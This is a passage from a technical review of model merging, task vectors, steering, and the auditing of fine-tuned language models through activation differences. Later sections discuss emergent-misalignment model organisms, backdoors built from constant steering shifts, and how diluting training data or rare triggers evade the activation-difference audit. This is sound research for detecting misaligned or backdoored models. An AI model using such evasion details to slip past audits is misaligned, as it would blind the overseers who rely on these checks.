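If the gradients for satellite images are perpendicular to those for cars, training on satellite images leaves the outputs for cars unchanged. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues decomposed the kernel of a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite images and found that the functions the model used for the task were concentrated on satellite images and weak on cars. Localized functions are sufficient for disentanglement but not always necessary, because the effects of several spread-out functions can cancel.

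This separation seems to come from pre-training. When the experiment started from random weights instead, the small model averaged 48.5% on the individual tasks, but adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. Training in the linearized model didn't help. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the specialists trained from random weights performed poorly even before merging (the largest model reached only 18.0%), but that alone doesn't explain why the merged model lost nearly everything they had learned.

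### Task vectors as gradients

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, explain addition by the way training produces the vectors. In full-batch gradient descent, the optimizer computes the gradient over the whole training set before each step, so one epoch (one pass through the data) is a single step. For task t with loss L_t and learning rate η, that step gives

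τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ)

Adding λ times the sum of the task vectors to the base model gives

θ_new = θ − λη(∇L₁(θ) + ∇L₂(θ) + … + ∇L_T(θ))

This is one step of joint training on all the tasks with learning rate λη, so task arithmetic and multitask training are equivalent after one such epoch.

They separate in the next epoch, because each specialist then computes its gradient at its own new weights, while joint training computes all the gradients at shared weights. Let gₜ and Hₜ be the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of task t's loss at the base weights. With two tasks and λ = 1, expanding the next gradient to first order gives

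sum of task vectors = −2η(g₁ + g₂) + η²(H₁g₁ + H₂g₂)
joint training = −2η(g₁ + g₂) + η²(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂)

up to terms in η³. The parts proportional to η agree, and the difference between the two lines is −η²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁). Each term multiplies one task's curvature by the other task's gradient, so the error measures how much a step on one task would have changed the next step on the other.

A model with one weight shows the effect. Let the weight start at 0, let the losses be ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)², and let η be 0.1. After one epoch the task vectors are 0.1 and 0.3, and their sum, 0.4, equals the change from joint training. After two epochs the task vectors sum to 0.76, while joint training has reached 0.72. If the specialists train until they converge, the task vectors are 1 and 3. Their sum is 4, but joint training converges to 2, so scaling the sum by λ = 0.5 gives the joint result.

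Zhou and colleagues prove the general result for any number of tasks and epochs, and bound the coefficient of the η² error for feed-forward networks with bounded weights. The bound grows as k(k − 1)/2 for k epochs, so it is ten times as large after five epochs as after two. This suggests that short fine-tunes should merge better relative to their individual performance. On seven image tasks, merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. In these runs, the first epoch usually contributed the largest share of the gradient norm, and the gradients of epochs two to five all had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient.

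The experiments support the theory only indirectly. In practice, an epoch of fine-tuning consists of many small steps on different batches, often with the Adam optimizer, so even a one-epoch task vector isn't a single gradient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this kind of training and that their error bound doesn't cover transformers. Anyone who saves checkpoints during fine-tuning can still follow the practical advice and try merging the early ones.

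### Aligned, irrelevant and contradictory tasks

Zhou and colleagues compare a merged model with a jointly trained one, but don't guarantee that either performs well. Li and colleagues prove such a guarantee in a much simplified setting, where a nonlinear transformer has one layer and one attention head, and each task has two possible answers. Each task also has its own pattern vector μ, and each input is a sequence that mixes copies of μ, copies of −μ and irrelevant vectors. The correct answer depends on whether μ or −μ occurs more often.

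Let κ be the dot product of the two tasks' pattern vectors, both of length 1. The tasks are aligned if κ is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative. Li and colleagues add the full vector for task 1 and λ times the vector for task 2. They prove that the merged model does well on both tasks if

κ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − κ + β

where β is a small constant that depends on the training. The more the tasks have in common, the less of the second vector the model needs. A very large λ is still harmful, because the bound on the error for task 1 contains a term |λ|β. If the tasks contradict each other, no λ gives low error on both. For removing task 2 while keeping task 1, the theory favours irrelevant and contradictory tasks, in line with the coloured-digit results described earlier.

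Experiments with the same digits also match the theory when tasks are combined. Li and colleagues estimated κ by running both fine-tuned models on both test sets, subtracting each model's average output, and taking the mean cosine similarity of what remained.

| Relation between the tasks | Estimated κ | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.16 | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
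| Aligned | 0.89 | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |

The best values of λ are consistent with the theorem, which requires λ to be at least 0.84 for the irrelevant pair and 0.11 for the aligned pair if β is ignored. Estimating κ requires no labels and no merged model, so it is an easy check to make before merging. A strongly negative estimate suggests that scaling the vectors won't make them compatible.

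Li and colleagues also combined two task vectors to handle a new task that resembled one of the old tasks and partly contradicted the other. Adding 1.2 times the similar task's vector and subtracting 0.6 times the other gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two fine-tuned models and 92.2% for training on the new task. They chose these coefficients by their accuracy on the new task itself, so the 91.7% is somewhat optimistic.

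The network in the proof starts from small random weights, and its task vectors combine, but those of randomly initialized image models didn't in the experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. The results differ possibly because the simplified data in the proof already contain a single clean direction for each task. In a real network, pre-training may have to create such directions before fine-tuning can use them.

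### Training vectors not to interfere

If disentanglement is what makes addition work, fine-tuning can aim for it directly. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, do this with a method called TAK, which adds a penalty to the training loss. In a linearized model, adding τ₂ changes the output on an input x by J(x)τ₂, where the Jacobian J(x) contains the gradient of every output. The average squared change over the inputs of task 1 is therefore

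average of ‖J(x)τ₂‖² = τ₂ᵀGτ₂, with G = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

Penalizing this quantity while training τ₂ helps limit the effect of τ₂ on task 1. Once G has been computed, τ₂ can be trained without data from task 1. But G has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so it is too large to store for a real network.

TAK approximates G one layer at a time with two much smaller matrices. A is the average of aaᵀ over the layer's input activations, and B is a similar average for the gradients of the model's outputs with respect to the layer's output. The penalty for the layer's weight difference is then

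‖B^½ ΔW A^½‖²_F

A is the second-moment matrix C used earlier to weight singular directions by the data. Here it steers the new update away from directions that other tasks use, and B accounts for how strongly each output direction affects the final result.

Porrello and colleagues tested it on the eight image tasks. Specialists trained separately averaged 90.9% with the small CLIP model and 93.8% with the large one, and the merged models reached the following accuracies:

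| Fine-tuning method | Small CLIP, λ = 1 | Small CLIP, tuned λ | Large CLIP, λ = 1 | Large CLIP, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 45.3% | 84.5% |
| Linearized | 76.7% | 78.8% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Linearized, penalty from other tasks' data | 85.0% | 85.6% | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| Linearized, TAK | 85.8% | 86.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |

With TAK, tuning λ hardly matters, which helps when validation data isn't available for all the tasks. TAK also lowered the small model's accuracy on a subtracted task to 3.4%, compared with 9.3% for linearized training without the penalty, while preserving slightly more accuracy on the control task. The gain was smaller on six language tasks with T5-base, where TAK scored 78.7, compared with 76.9 for linearized training and 81.3 for the penalty that uses the other tasks' data.

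"Dataless" in the title means that developers don't have to exchange training data. Someone still has to compute A and B from examples of every other task, but 128 examples per task were enough, and the computation took four minutes for all eight tasks. The method acts during training, so it can't repair models that are already fine-tuned. It works best in the linearized model. When Porrello and colleagues combined it with ordinary fine-tuning of the attention layers alone, the small model reached 83.1% with a tuned λ but only 60.3% with λ = 1.

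As a side effect of the penalty, ‖J(x)τ‖² is close to zero after training with TAK for most inputs that don't belong to the vector's own task. A high value therefore indicates that an input resembles the fine-tuning data, and Porrello and colleagues suggest using this value to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Combining outputs instead of weights

One can also leave the weights alone and combine the models' predictions. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, apply the task arithmetic formula to the logarithms of next-token probabilities. With a base model p_b and fine-tuned models p₁ and p₂, the combined prediction is

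log p_new = log p_b + (log p₁ − log p_b) + (log p₂ − log p_b) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Their simplest example has a base model that copies text, a fine-tune that replaces every A with B, and another that replaces every C with D. At an A, the second fine-tune agrees with the base, so its term is zero and the combined model follows the first. At a C, the roles reverse.

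Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination is correct if at most one fine-tuned model differs from the base at any point in the text. This condition is a counterpart of weight disentanglement that applies to positions in the output instead of kinds of input. The method avoids conflicts between weights and works across different architectures if the models share a vocabulary. But it has to run all the models for every token, whereas a merged model takes no more compute to run than the base.

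### Adding an update to a related model

A developer who has an instruction-tuned version of one base model may want to give the same training to another checkpoint of the same architecture. The formula is

θ_new = θ_other + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

Chat Vector adds the weight difference between an instruction-tuned model and its base to a base model that has had further pre-training in a new language, and Param∆ adds it to an updated version of the base model. In both cases the aim is to avoid repeating the instruction tuning, which can require data that the original developer hasn't published.

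If the other checkpoint descends from the same base, its weights are θ_base + δ, where δ is the change from the further training. Adding τ gives θ_base + δ + τ, which is the base plus two task vectors. The two changes can conflict, and the developer can check for conflicts as in any other merge.

Here, however, the instruction-tuning update must affect inputs unlike those it was trained on, without undoing what the model has learned about the new language. If the tuning used mostly English conversations, a perfectly disentangled vector would leave the answers in the new language unchanged, so strict disentanglement isn't the goal.

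The linear approximation shows why the shared ancestor matters. Adding τ to the other model changes its output by about ∇f(x; θ_other)·τ, but fine-tuning fitted τ to the gradients at θ_base. The gradients remain similar if further training has moved the weights only a little. If the other model started from different random weights, there is no reason to expect its gradients to align with τ, and in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions two unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular.

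In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) copied task vectors unchanged between image-text models with the same architecture but different pre-training, adding two tasks at a time. Average accuracy stayed at 56.7% on one task and 56.0% on the other. Adding task vectors at the same strength to the models they came from raised accuracy by about 20 points.

### Reordered hidden units

Two networks can compute the same function and have incompatible weights. For example, suppose an MLP with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has an input matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and output weights (1, 2). Swapping the hidden units changes the rows to (0, 1) and (3, 0) and the output weights to (2, 1), but every input still gives the same output. Yet the difference between the weights is large: subtracting the original input matrix from the new one gives the rows (−3, 1) and (3, −1).

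Adding an update has the same problem. If fine-tuning the original network adds (0.5, 0) to the first row, it strengthens the unit that responds to the first input. In the reordered network, the same update changes the unit that responds to the second input.

Permutation alignment reorders the units before the subtraction. For each hidden layer, it looks for the ordering that best matches one model's units to the other's, based on their weights or activations. If P is the matrix that reorders the units, an update to the input matrix becomes PΔW_in, and an update to the output matrix becomes ΔW_outPᵀ. In the example, P moves the row (0.5, 0) from first place to second, where the matching unit is. Zhou and colleagues mention several merging methods of this type, including Git Re-Basin. They also mention earlier work that found straight low-loss paths between models with a shared initialization.

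Models with a common ancestor don't need this alignment, because fine-tuning takes small steps from the base weights and normally leaves the units in place. For unrelated models, alignment is only a partial solution. They may have learned different features, in which case no ordering gives a close match. In a transformer, their residual streams may also differ by a rotation, which mixes coordinates rather than reordering them. If the layers have different widths, some units have no counterpart.

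### Platonic Task Arithmetic

Park and Cho transfer fine-tuning between image-text models like CLIP without matching their weights. They record how fine-tuning changes one model's outputs, then edit another model to produce the same change. The method's name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave because they suggest that the updates in different models are shadows of one shared object.

Their record of a task is a matrix called a Universal Task Descriptor. For each of N sample images and M captions, it contains the change that fine-tuning causes in the cosine similarity of their vectors:

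U = (similarity after fine-tuning) − (similarity before)

Suppose the similarity between a satellite photograph and the caption "a forest" rises from 0.20 to 0.31, while its similarity to "a river" falls from 0.22 to 0.15. The row for that photograph is (0.11, −0.07). The matrix has N rows and M columns regardless of the size of the model's internal vectors, so descriptors from different architectures are directly comparable.

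To transfer a task, Park and Cho look for a matrix K that changes each image vector v in the target model to v + αKv, where α sets the strength. Let F contain the target's vectors for the sample images, one per row, and let G contain its vectors for the captions. The edit changes the similarities by about αFKᵀGᵀ, so they find K by solving

FKᵀGᵀ ≈ U

with regularized least squares. If the model's last layer is a matrix W, the edit replaces it with (I + αK)W, and the model keeps its size and speed. Edits for several tasks combine by adding their matrices K, and a negative sign removes a task. A slower version trains a LoRA adapter in the target to reproduce the descriptor, which takes about ten minutes on one GPU for each pair of tasks.

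The idea depends on different models changing in similar ways. Across six model families and eight tasks, descriptors of the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for different tasks in the same model. The gap supports a shared component, but 0.47 is still far from 1, which would mean the descriptors pointed in the same direction. Park and Cho estimate that the part specific to each model is about as large as the shared part.

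In the main test, a target received two tasks from two other model families. Its average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 79.1% on one task and from 61.0% to 72.6% on the other. With its own descriptors, the target reached 83.6% and 76.7%, so the transfer achieved 80% and 74% of those gains. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.3% to 69.1%. A random matrix with the same size and norm as the descriptor lowered accuracy on everything, so the gains can't be explained by the size of the edit alone.

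Among models with the same architecture, Park and Cho could also compare the method with GradFix, which adapts a weight update to its new model with the help of labelled examples:

| Method | First task | Second task | CIFAR-100 (control) | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 56.7% | 56.0% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| GradFix | 70.5% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 70.4% |
| Descriptor, last layer only | 77.6% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
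| Descriptor, LoRA adapter | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.2% | 69.9% |

The adapter did best on the transferred tasks without using labels, but the methods applied updates at different strengths, with GradFix using a quarter of each update's full size. Ordinary distillation, which trains the target to imitate the source models on the same images, gave higher accuracy on the transferred tasks but lost between 5.3 and 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.5 for the adapter. Someone who cares only about the new tasks might reasonably prefer distillation.

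Subtracting a descriptor from another model lowered accuracy on the unwanted task from 61.0% to 25.8%, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. Halving the strength reduced the drop on the unwanted task from 35.2 points to 23.0, and the drops on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to 1.0 and 1.7.

The edits also carried over to images and class names that Park and Cho hadn't used to fit them. Combining two satellite-image tasks from another model family raised accuracy on a third from 70.4% to 76.1%, though a single task gave 75.5% by itself. On car models and the SUN397 scenes, transfer barely raised accuracy, and even the target's own descriptor added no more than two points. Task analogies didn't carry over between models.

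The method needs unlabelled sample images and a list of class names for each task. It also needs a second encoder that places captions in the same space as the images. Park and Cho obtained similar but smaller gains with models that link sound and text. The method doesn't yet apply to ordinary language models, which handle only text and have no second encoder to compare against.

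## Measuring the average shift in activations

A task vector is the change fine-tuning made to a model's weights, but how that change affects the activations depends on the input text. The most direct way to measure the effect is to run the same text through the base and fine-tuned models, subtract the activations at matching layers and token positions, and average the differences over many texts. If the fine-tuning data covered one narrow subject, the average can reveal that subject even when the texts are unrelated to it.

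### Computing the average

Let h_base and h_tuned be the two models' residual streams at the same layer and token position. The average shift is

δ̄ = average over texts of (h_tuned − h_base)

Suppose the base activations for two texts are (1, 4) and (3, 0), and the fine-tuned ones are (3, 5) and (5, −1). The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their average, δ̄, is (2, 0). The first coordinate shifts by the same amount in both texts, while the shifts in the second coordinate cancel in the average.

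The subtraction makes sense if both models split text into the same tokens and use the same coordinates for the residual stream, as a base model and its fine-tune normally do. If the matrix M of an affine map is fixed to the identity, δ̄ is the offset that minimizes the squared error.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this average into an auditing method called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through both models and averaged the difference between their residual streams at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions. Many models put the same marker token at the start of every text. Because a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, each model's activation at that token is identical for all texts, and a single text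 would give the same average there.

The most informative position varied between models. Minder and colleagues examined up to 128 positions and found that later ones still contained some information about the fine-tuning, though generally less.

### Translating the vector into words and behaviour

The logit lens (2020) treats δ̄ as if it were the model's final activation. It applies the last normalization step and the output matrix, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope (2024) instead sends the vector through the model's remaining layers. Its prompt contains three arbitrary tokens, each written twice with an arrow between the copies, and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, the researcher replaces the activation with λδ̄, where λ sets the strength. Because the prompt repeats each token, the model tends to predict tokens related to the inserted vector.

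Because tokens from the prompt can contaminate the list, Minder and colleagues used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked highly in all of them. They tried 30 values of λ and had GPT-5 mini choose the one that gave the most coherent list. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Patchscope gave more relevant tokens than the logit lens.

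The other way to interpret δ̄ is to steer with it, adding αδ̄ to the activations at every token position while the fine-tuned model generates text. Fine-tuning has already shifted the activations in this direction, so steering exaggerates the change, much as scaling a task vector by λ > 1 does. When Minder and colleagues asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?" and recommended high-growth stocks.

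They looked for the largest α at which at least eight of ten sampled answers remained coherent. Some limit is necessary. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two chat models, preference for the target concept rose roughly linearly with the steering coefficient and then levelled off. The probability of a coherent, on-task answer was highest when the coefficient was near zero and declined as it grew. Scaling a LoRA update or a change to a single weight matrix gave similar curves.

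The best layer depends on how one uses the vector. In two small models, the token lists became more relevant towards the last layer, but steering worked best with vectors from the middle layers.

### Tests on 33 narrowly trained models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on model organisms derived from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning data | Models | Example |
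|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents asserting false facts | 20 | Cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Narrow harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment | 6 | Risky financial advice |
| A word-guessing game | 6 | Hints about "leaf" that never reveal the word |
| Number sequences that instil a preference | 1 | A liking for cats |

At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. Average activations from either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. GPT-5 mini graded relevance and had access to the correct answer, so the exact percentages depend on the grader. Two other graders counted fewer tokens as relevant but found the same large gap.

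A list of relevant tokens is useful only if someone who doesn't know the purpose of the fine-tuning can interpret it. Minder and colleagues gave the lists and steered answers to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe that purpose. A black-box agent instead received unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts. Some agents could also send prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. GPT-5 mini graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

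| Investigator | Extra prompts | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a misaligned model, identifying the rough topic, such as medicine, was enough for a score of 2, even without noticing that the advice was bad. A score of 4 required recognizing that the training was unsafe. The activation differences therefore revealed the subject far more reliably than the details.

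The paper's abstract claims a more than 30-fold improvement on specific details, which seems to come from the 30% and 1% in the last column. One per cent of 33 models is less than one model, so the figure may count individual runs. A ratio with such a small denominator is also unstable. With the weaker GPT-5 Chat as the investigator, the shares were 60% and 6% in a single run. Black-box agents did well on the word-guessing models, which openly described the game.

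The results also depended little on which earlier model was subtracted. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model with the pre-trained model it was built from, so that the difference also included all of the chat training. In tests with false facts on two model families, this weakened the trace but didn't significantly change the investigator's grades. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so LoRA wasn't the cause.

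### Why unrelated text reveals the training subject

If every training document concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes on every input. The training data contains no other texts on which this shift would be a mistake. Minder and colleagues describe the result as a form of overfitting and tested the idea by undoing the shift. They replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ̄ with the base model's:

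h_new = Ph_base + (I − P)h_tuned, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

For example, if δ̄ points along the first coordinate, h_base = (2, 5) and h_tuned = (6, 4), the new activation is (2, 4).

In three small models trained on false facts, this replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift helped the models predict them. On web text, it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if they had overfitted. For Gemma, the loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that any replacement was disruptive.

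Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes the model less likely to apply the shift everywhere. In one experiment, up to 80,000 web texts were added to the 40,000 false-fact documents. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no investigator achieved an average grade above 2. In the Llama model, 4,000 web texts reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This decline in learning was smaller in the other two models.

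Ordinary chat data had a weaker effect on the misaligned models. When Minder and colleagues mixed UltraChat conversations into the harmful advice, the trace shrank but didn't disappear, and investigators who used it still beat the black-box agent that had 50 prompts. The models remained misaligned, though their rates of misalignment were slightly lower for some kinds of advice. Emergent misalignment can therefore occur even when the training data includes harmless conversations.

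Another countermeasure was to remove the δ̄ directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. A substantial trace remained in all three models tested, and the investigator's grades fell for only one of them.

### Are narrow model organisms realistic?

Minder and colleagues warn that narrow model organisms may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. A detection method can succeed on them by finding a constant trace of the fine-tuning subject, which a model trained on varied data might not have. The concern also applies to the AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents. They recommend adding as much unrelated data to a model organism's training as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

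Their comparison with ordinary chat training supports the warning. For three pairs of pre-trained and chat models, the average shift gave no clear sign of the training data. However, they didn't have the real data, so they used a public chat dataset instead. Chat training also has no single subject for a token list to reveal, so the test could miss a constant change in tone or format.

Three image-and-text models trained on biomedical, food or satellite images fell between the two extremes. The trace was almost absent, but an investigator using only the activation differences beat a black-box agent that had 50 prompts. When the investigator could also send five prompts, it did no better than the black-box agents. It couldn't send images and often wasted its prompts by describing imaginary ones.

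Many public fine-tunes are narrow, and for these the average shift is still a useful first check that takes little compute. But a developer who wants to hide the subject of the fine-tuning can dilute the training data, so a missing trace isn't evidence that the fine-tuning was harmless.

### When a weight change acts like a constant shift

Xu and colleagues put steering vectors and weight differences into one formula. If an intervention adds c₁ΔW to a layer's weights and c₂Δb to its offset, the output for an input a changes by

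c₁ΔWa + c₂Δb

Steering is the case where c₁ = 0. To see when a weight change has a similar effect, let ā be the average input and split the change into two parts:

ΔWa = ΔWā + ΔW(a − ā)

The term ΔWā is the same for every text, so the weight change acts like a steering vector if ΔW(a − ā) is small. This happens when the inputs hardly vary along ΔW's input directions.

The average shift can be the same whether an update affects every text equally or only a few texts strongly. For example, a rank-one update with singular value 2 adds ΔWa = 2(v·a)u. If v·a = 3 for every text, the update always adds 6u. If v·a is 30 for one text in ten and 0 for the rest, the update adds 60u for that one text and nothing for the others, so the average is again 6u.

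In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that act on the implications of facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. In many instances, LoRA essentially added a constant steering vector to the activations, which moved the model towards a general concept. Steering vectors trained from scratch, with the model's weights frozen, produced the same generalization.

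Adding a constant vector was enough to create a backdoor, although a backdoor should respond only to its trigger. This is possible because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later unit becomes active when its input exceeds 2, and the trigger contributes 1.5 to that input while ordinary text contributes 0. A constant shift of 1 raises these inputs to 2.5 and 1, so only the trigger activates the unit.

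### Functions that only one of them can express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a more general correspondence, in which the added vector can change with the input. In many current models, an MLP computes

MLP(h) = W_d a, with a = φ(p) ⊙ q, p = W_g h and q = W_u h

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Small changes to the three matrices change the output by about

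ΔW_d a + W_d[φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(p) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

Adding a small vector s to h before the MLP changes the output by about

W_d[φ′(p) ⊙ q ⊙ (W_g s) + φ(p) ⊙ (W_u s)]

The bracketed terms agree if W_g s = ΔW_g h and W_u s = ΔW_u h. The same s must satisfy both equations, so an exact solution may not exist, and if one does, it usually depends on h. The term ΔW_d a has no counterpart in the steering formula. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the whole block, where the added vector can also account for changes in the down-projection and in attention. Matching the fine-tuned model exactly at that point requires adding h_tuned − h_base, the difference that δ̄ averages.

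In their experiments, small input-dependent adapters after every block came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six benchmarks. Training one constant vector per layer fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points across four models. With Qwen 3 4B, the constant vectors scored 90.4% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 91.4% for full fine-tuning, but only 65.3% against 77.1% on ListOps, a test with long nested lists. A rank-8 adapter reached 74.0% on ListOps, but a rank-one adapter reached only 63.6%, even though its output can also vary with the input, so the gap isn't entirely due to the vectors being constant.

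The correspondence holds only for small changes, and some functions can be produced by only one of the two methods. In a simplified block whose input is a single number x, the base output is x + F(x), where F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the output weight rescales only F(x), while linear steering after the block multiplies the whole sum by one number.

| Desired function | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 | Fine-tuning | Linear steering |
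|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2F(x) | 9 | −3 | Possible | Impossible |
| ½x + ½F(x) | 3 | −1.5 | Impossible | Possible |
| ½x + F(x) | 4.5 | −1.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

Combining the two methods gives the last function, because ½(x + 2F(x)) = ½x + F(x). Adding a constant vector c instead gives a different function, x + F(x) + c. The example and the general proof by Adila and colleagues both keep F fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change F and the other layers, so the table shows the limits of one block rather than a whole model.

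### Do misaligned models share one direction?

If fine-tuning often shifts a model towards a general concept, models that became misaligned through different data might have moved in the same direction. To test this, researchers compare average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, as when building an ordinary steering vector. This helps isolate the misaligned behaviour, whereas the average shift between a base model and its fine-tune also includes the subject of the training data, such as stocks or medicine.

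Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models misaligned through different datasets converge on a common direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarizes their results, reporting that the directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 and that intervening along them could induce or reduce misalignment. Even at a similarity of 0.8, projecting one direction out of another leaves 60% of the second direction's length, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

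*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a counterexample to a universal misalignment direction, using two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's misalignment direction from its activations reduced its misalignment rate, but removing the same direction from the insecure-code model significantly increased that model's rate. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment depends on the training data and that a shared linear direction isn't universal. One failed transfer is enough to refute universality, but models trained on similar kinds of advice may still share a direction.

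The parts of the network that write along these directions may also overlap across fine-tunes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a separate misalignment direction for each fine-tune. It inserts the fine-tuned output of one attention head at a time into the base model's computation and measures how much that head contributes along the direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tune. Heads in the same location can still respond to different inputs, so this is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than a successful transfer between models would be.

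### Changes that the average hides

A large average shift is informative, but a small one can occur even when fine-tuning has changed the activations substantially. If fine-tuning moves half the activations by (2, 0) and the other half by (−2, 0), δ̄ is zero although every activation has changed. Rare changes also have little effect on the average. If a trigger occurs in one of 10,000 texts and moves the activation by 50, it contributes only 0.005. None of the 33 model organisms had a backdoor of this kind, so the investigator's 91% success rate doesn't apply to such backdoors.

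It therefore helps to record how much of the total change the average accounts for:

average of ‖δ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average of ‖δ − δ̄‖²

Here δ is the difference for one text. In the rank-one example, the average shift accounts for all of the squared change when every text shifts by 6u, but 10% (36 out of 360) when one text in ten shifts by 60u. If the share is low, the auditor should look at individual texts.

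Principal component analysis (PCA) can recover changes of opposite sign, which cancel in an average. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies it to the activation differences at the last 20 tokens and uses the main component as a steering vector. PCA normally subtracts the average first, so it complements the average but doesn't replace it. For the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), while PCA would find only the change in the second coordinate. A single principal component can still mix several conditional changes. Sparse-dictionary methods such as *Delta-Crosscoder* are designed to separate them by learning many directions from both models' activations and prioritizing those that changed.

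## Fitting an affine map between two models' activations

The average shift is a single vector, so it can't describe a change that differs from one text to the next. An affine map can describe some of these changes. If A is the base model and B the fine-tuned one, it has the form

h_B ≈ Mh_A + b

where h_A and h_B are their activations on the same token. Any M other than the identity makes the predicted change depend on the input. The same procedure works for two unrelated models.

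### From texts to a fitted map

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model.
2. Run the same texts through both models and record the residual stream at those layers, so that each token gives one pair (h_A, h_B).
3. Divide the texts into a fitting set and a held-out set. All the tokens of one text belong in the same set, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations.
4. Compute each model's average activation on the fitting set, h̄_A and h̄_B, and subtract it from that model's activations. This is called centring.
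5. Fit M to the centred pairs and set b = h̄_B − Mh̄_A.
6. Measure the prediction error on the held-out texts.

Unrelated models may split text into different tokens, which complicates step 2. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They recorded activations only at the last token of each text and cut the texts at word boundaries, so that this token belonged to the same word in every model.

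The usual score is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖h_B − prediction‖²) / (sum of ‖h_B − h̄_B‖²)

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always predicts the average activation scores 0. On held-out text the score can be negative.

### Four nested maps

The simplest map is the identity, which predicts that h_B equals h_A. It has nothing to fit.

The second map adds a shift. It minimizes the sum of ‖h_B − h_A − b‖², and the best b is the average shift.

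The third map allows a rotation as well as a shift. It minimizes

sum of ‖h_B − Qh_A − b‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q means that it preserves all lengths and angles, though it may include a reflection. Finding the best such Q is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which the SVD solves. Let S_BA be the sum of (h_B − h̄_B)(h_A − h̄_A)ᵀ over the fitting pairs. If its SVD is UDVᵀ, the best Q is UVᵀ.

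The full affine map minimizes the sum of ‖h_B − Mh_A − b‖² without any condition on M. With S_AA as the sum of (h_A − h̄_A)(h_A − h̄_A)ᵀ, the least-squares solution is

M = S_BA S_AA⁻¹

Ridge regression adds a penalty α‖M‖²_F to the squared error, which changes the solution to

M = S_BA (S_AA + αI)⁻¹

The penalty keeps M from growing large to fit noise, and it gives a solution even when S_AA has no inverse.

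Each of the first three maps is a special case of the next, so moving from the identity to unpenalized least squares never increases the error on the fitting set, though it can increase the error on held-out text.

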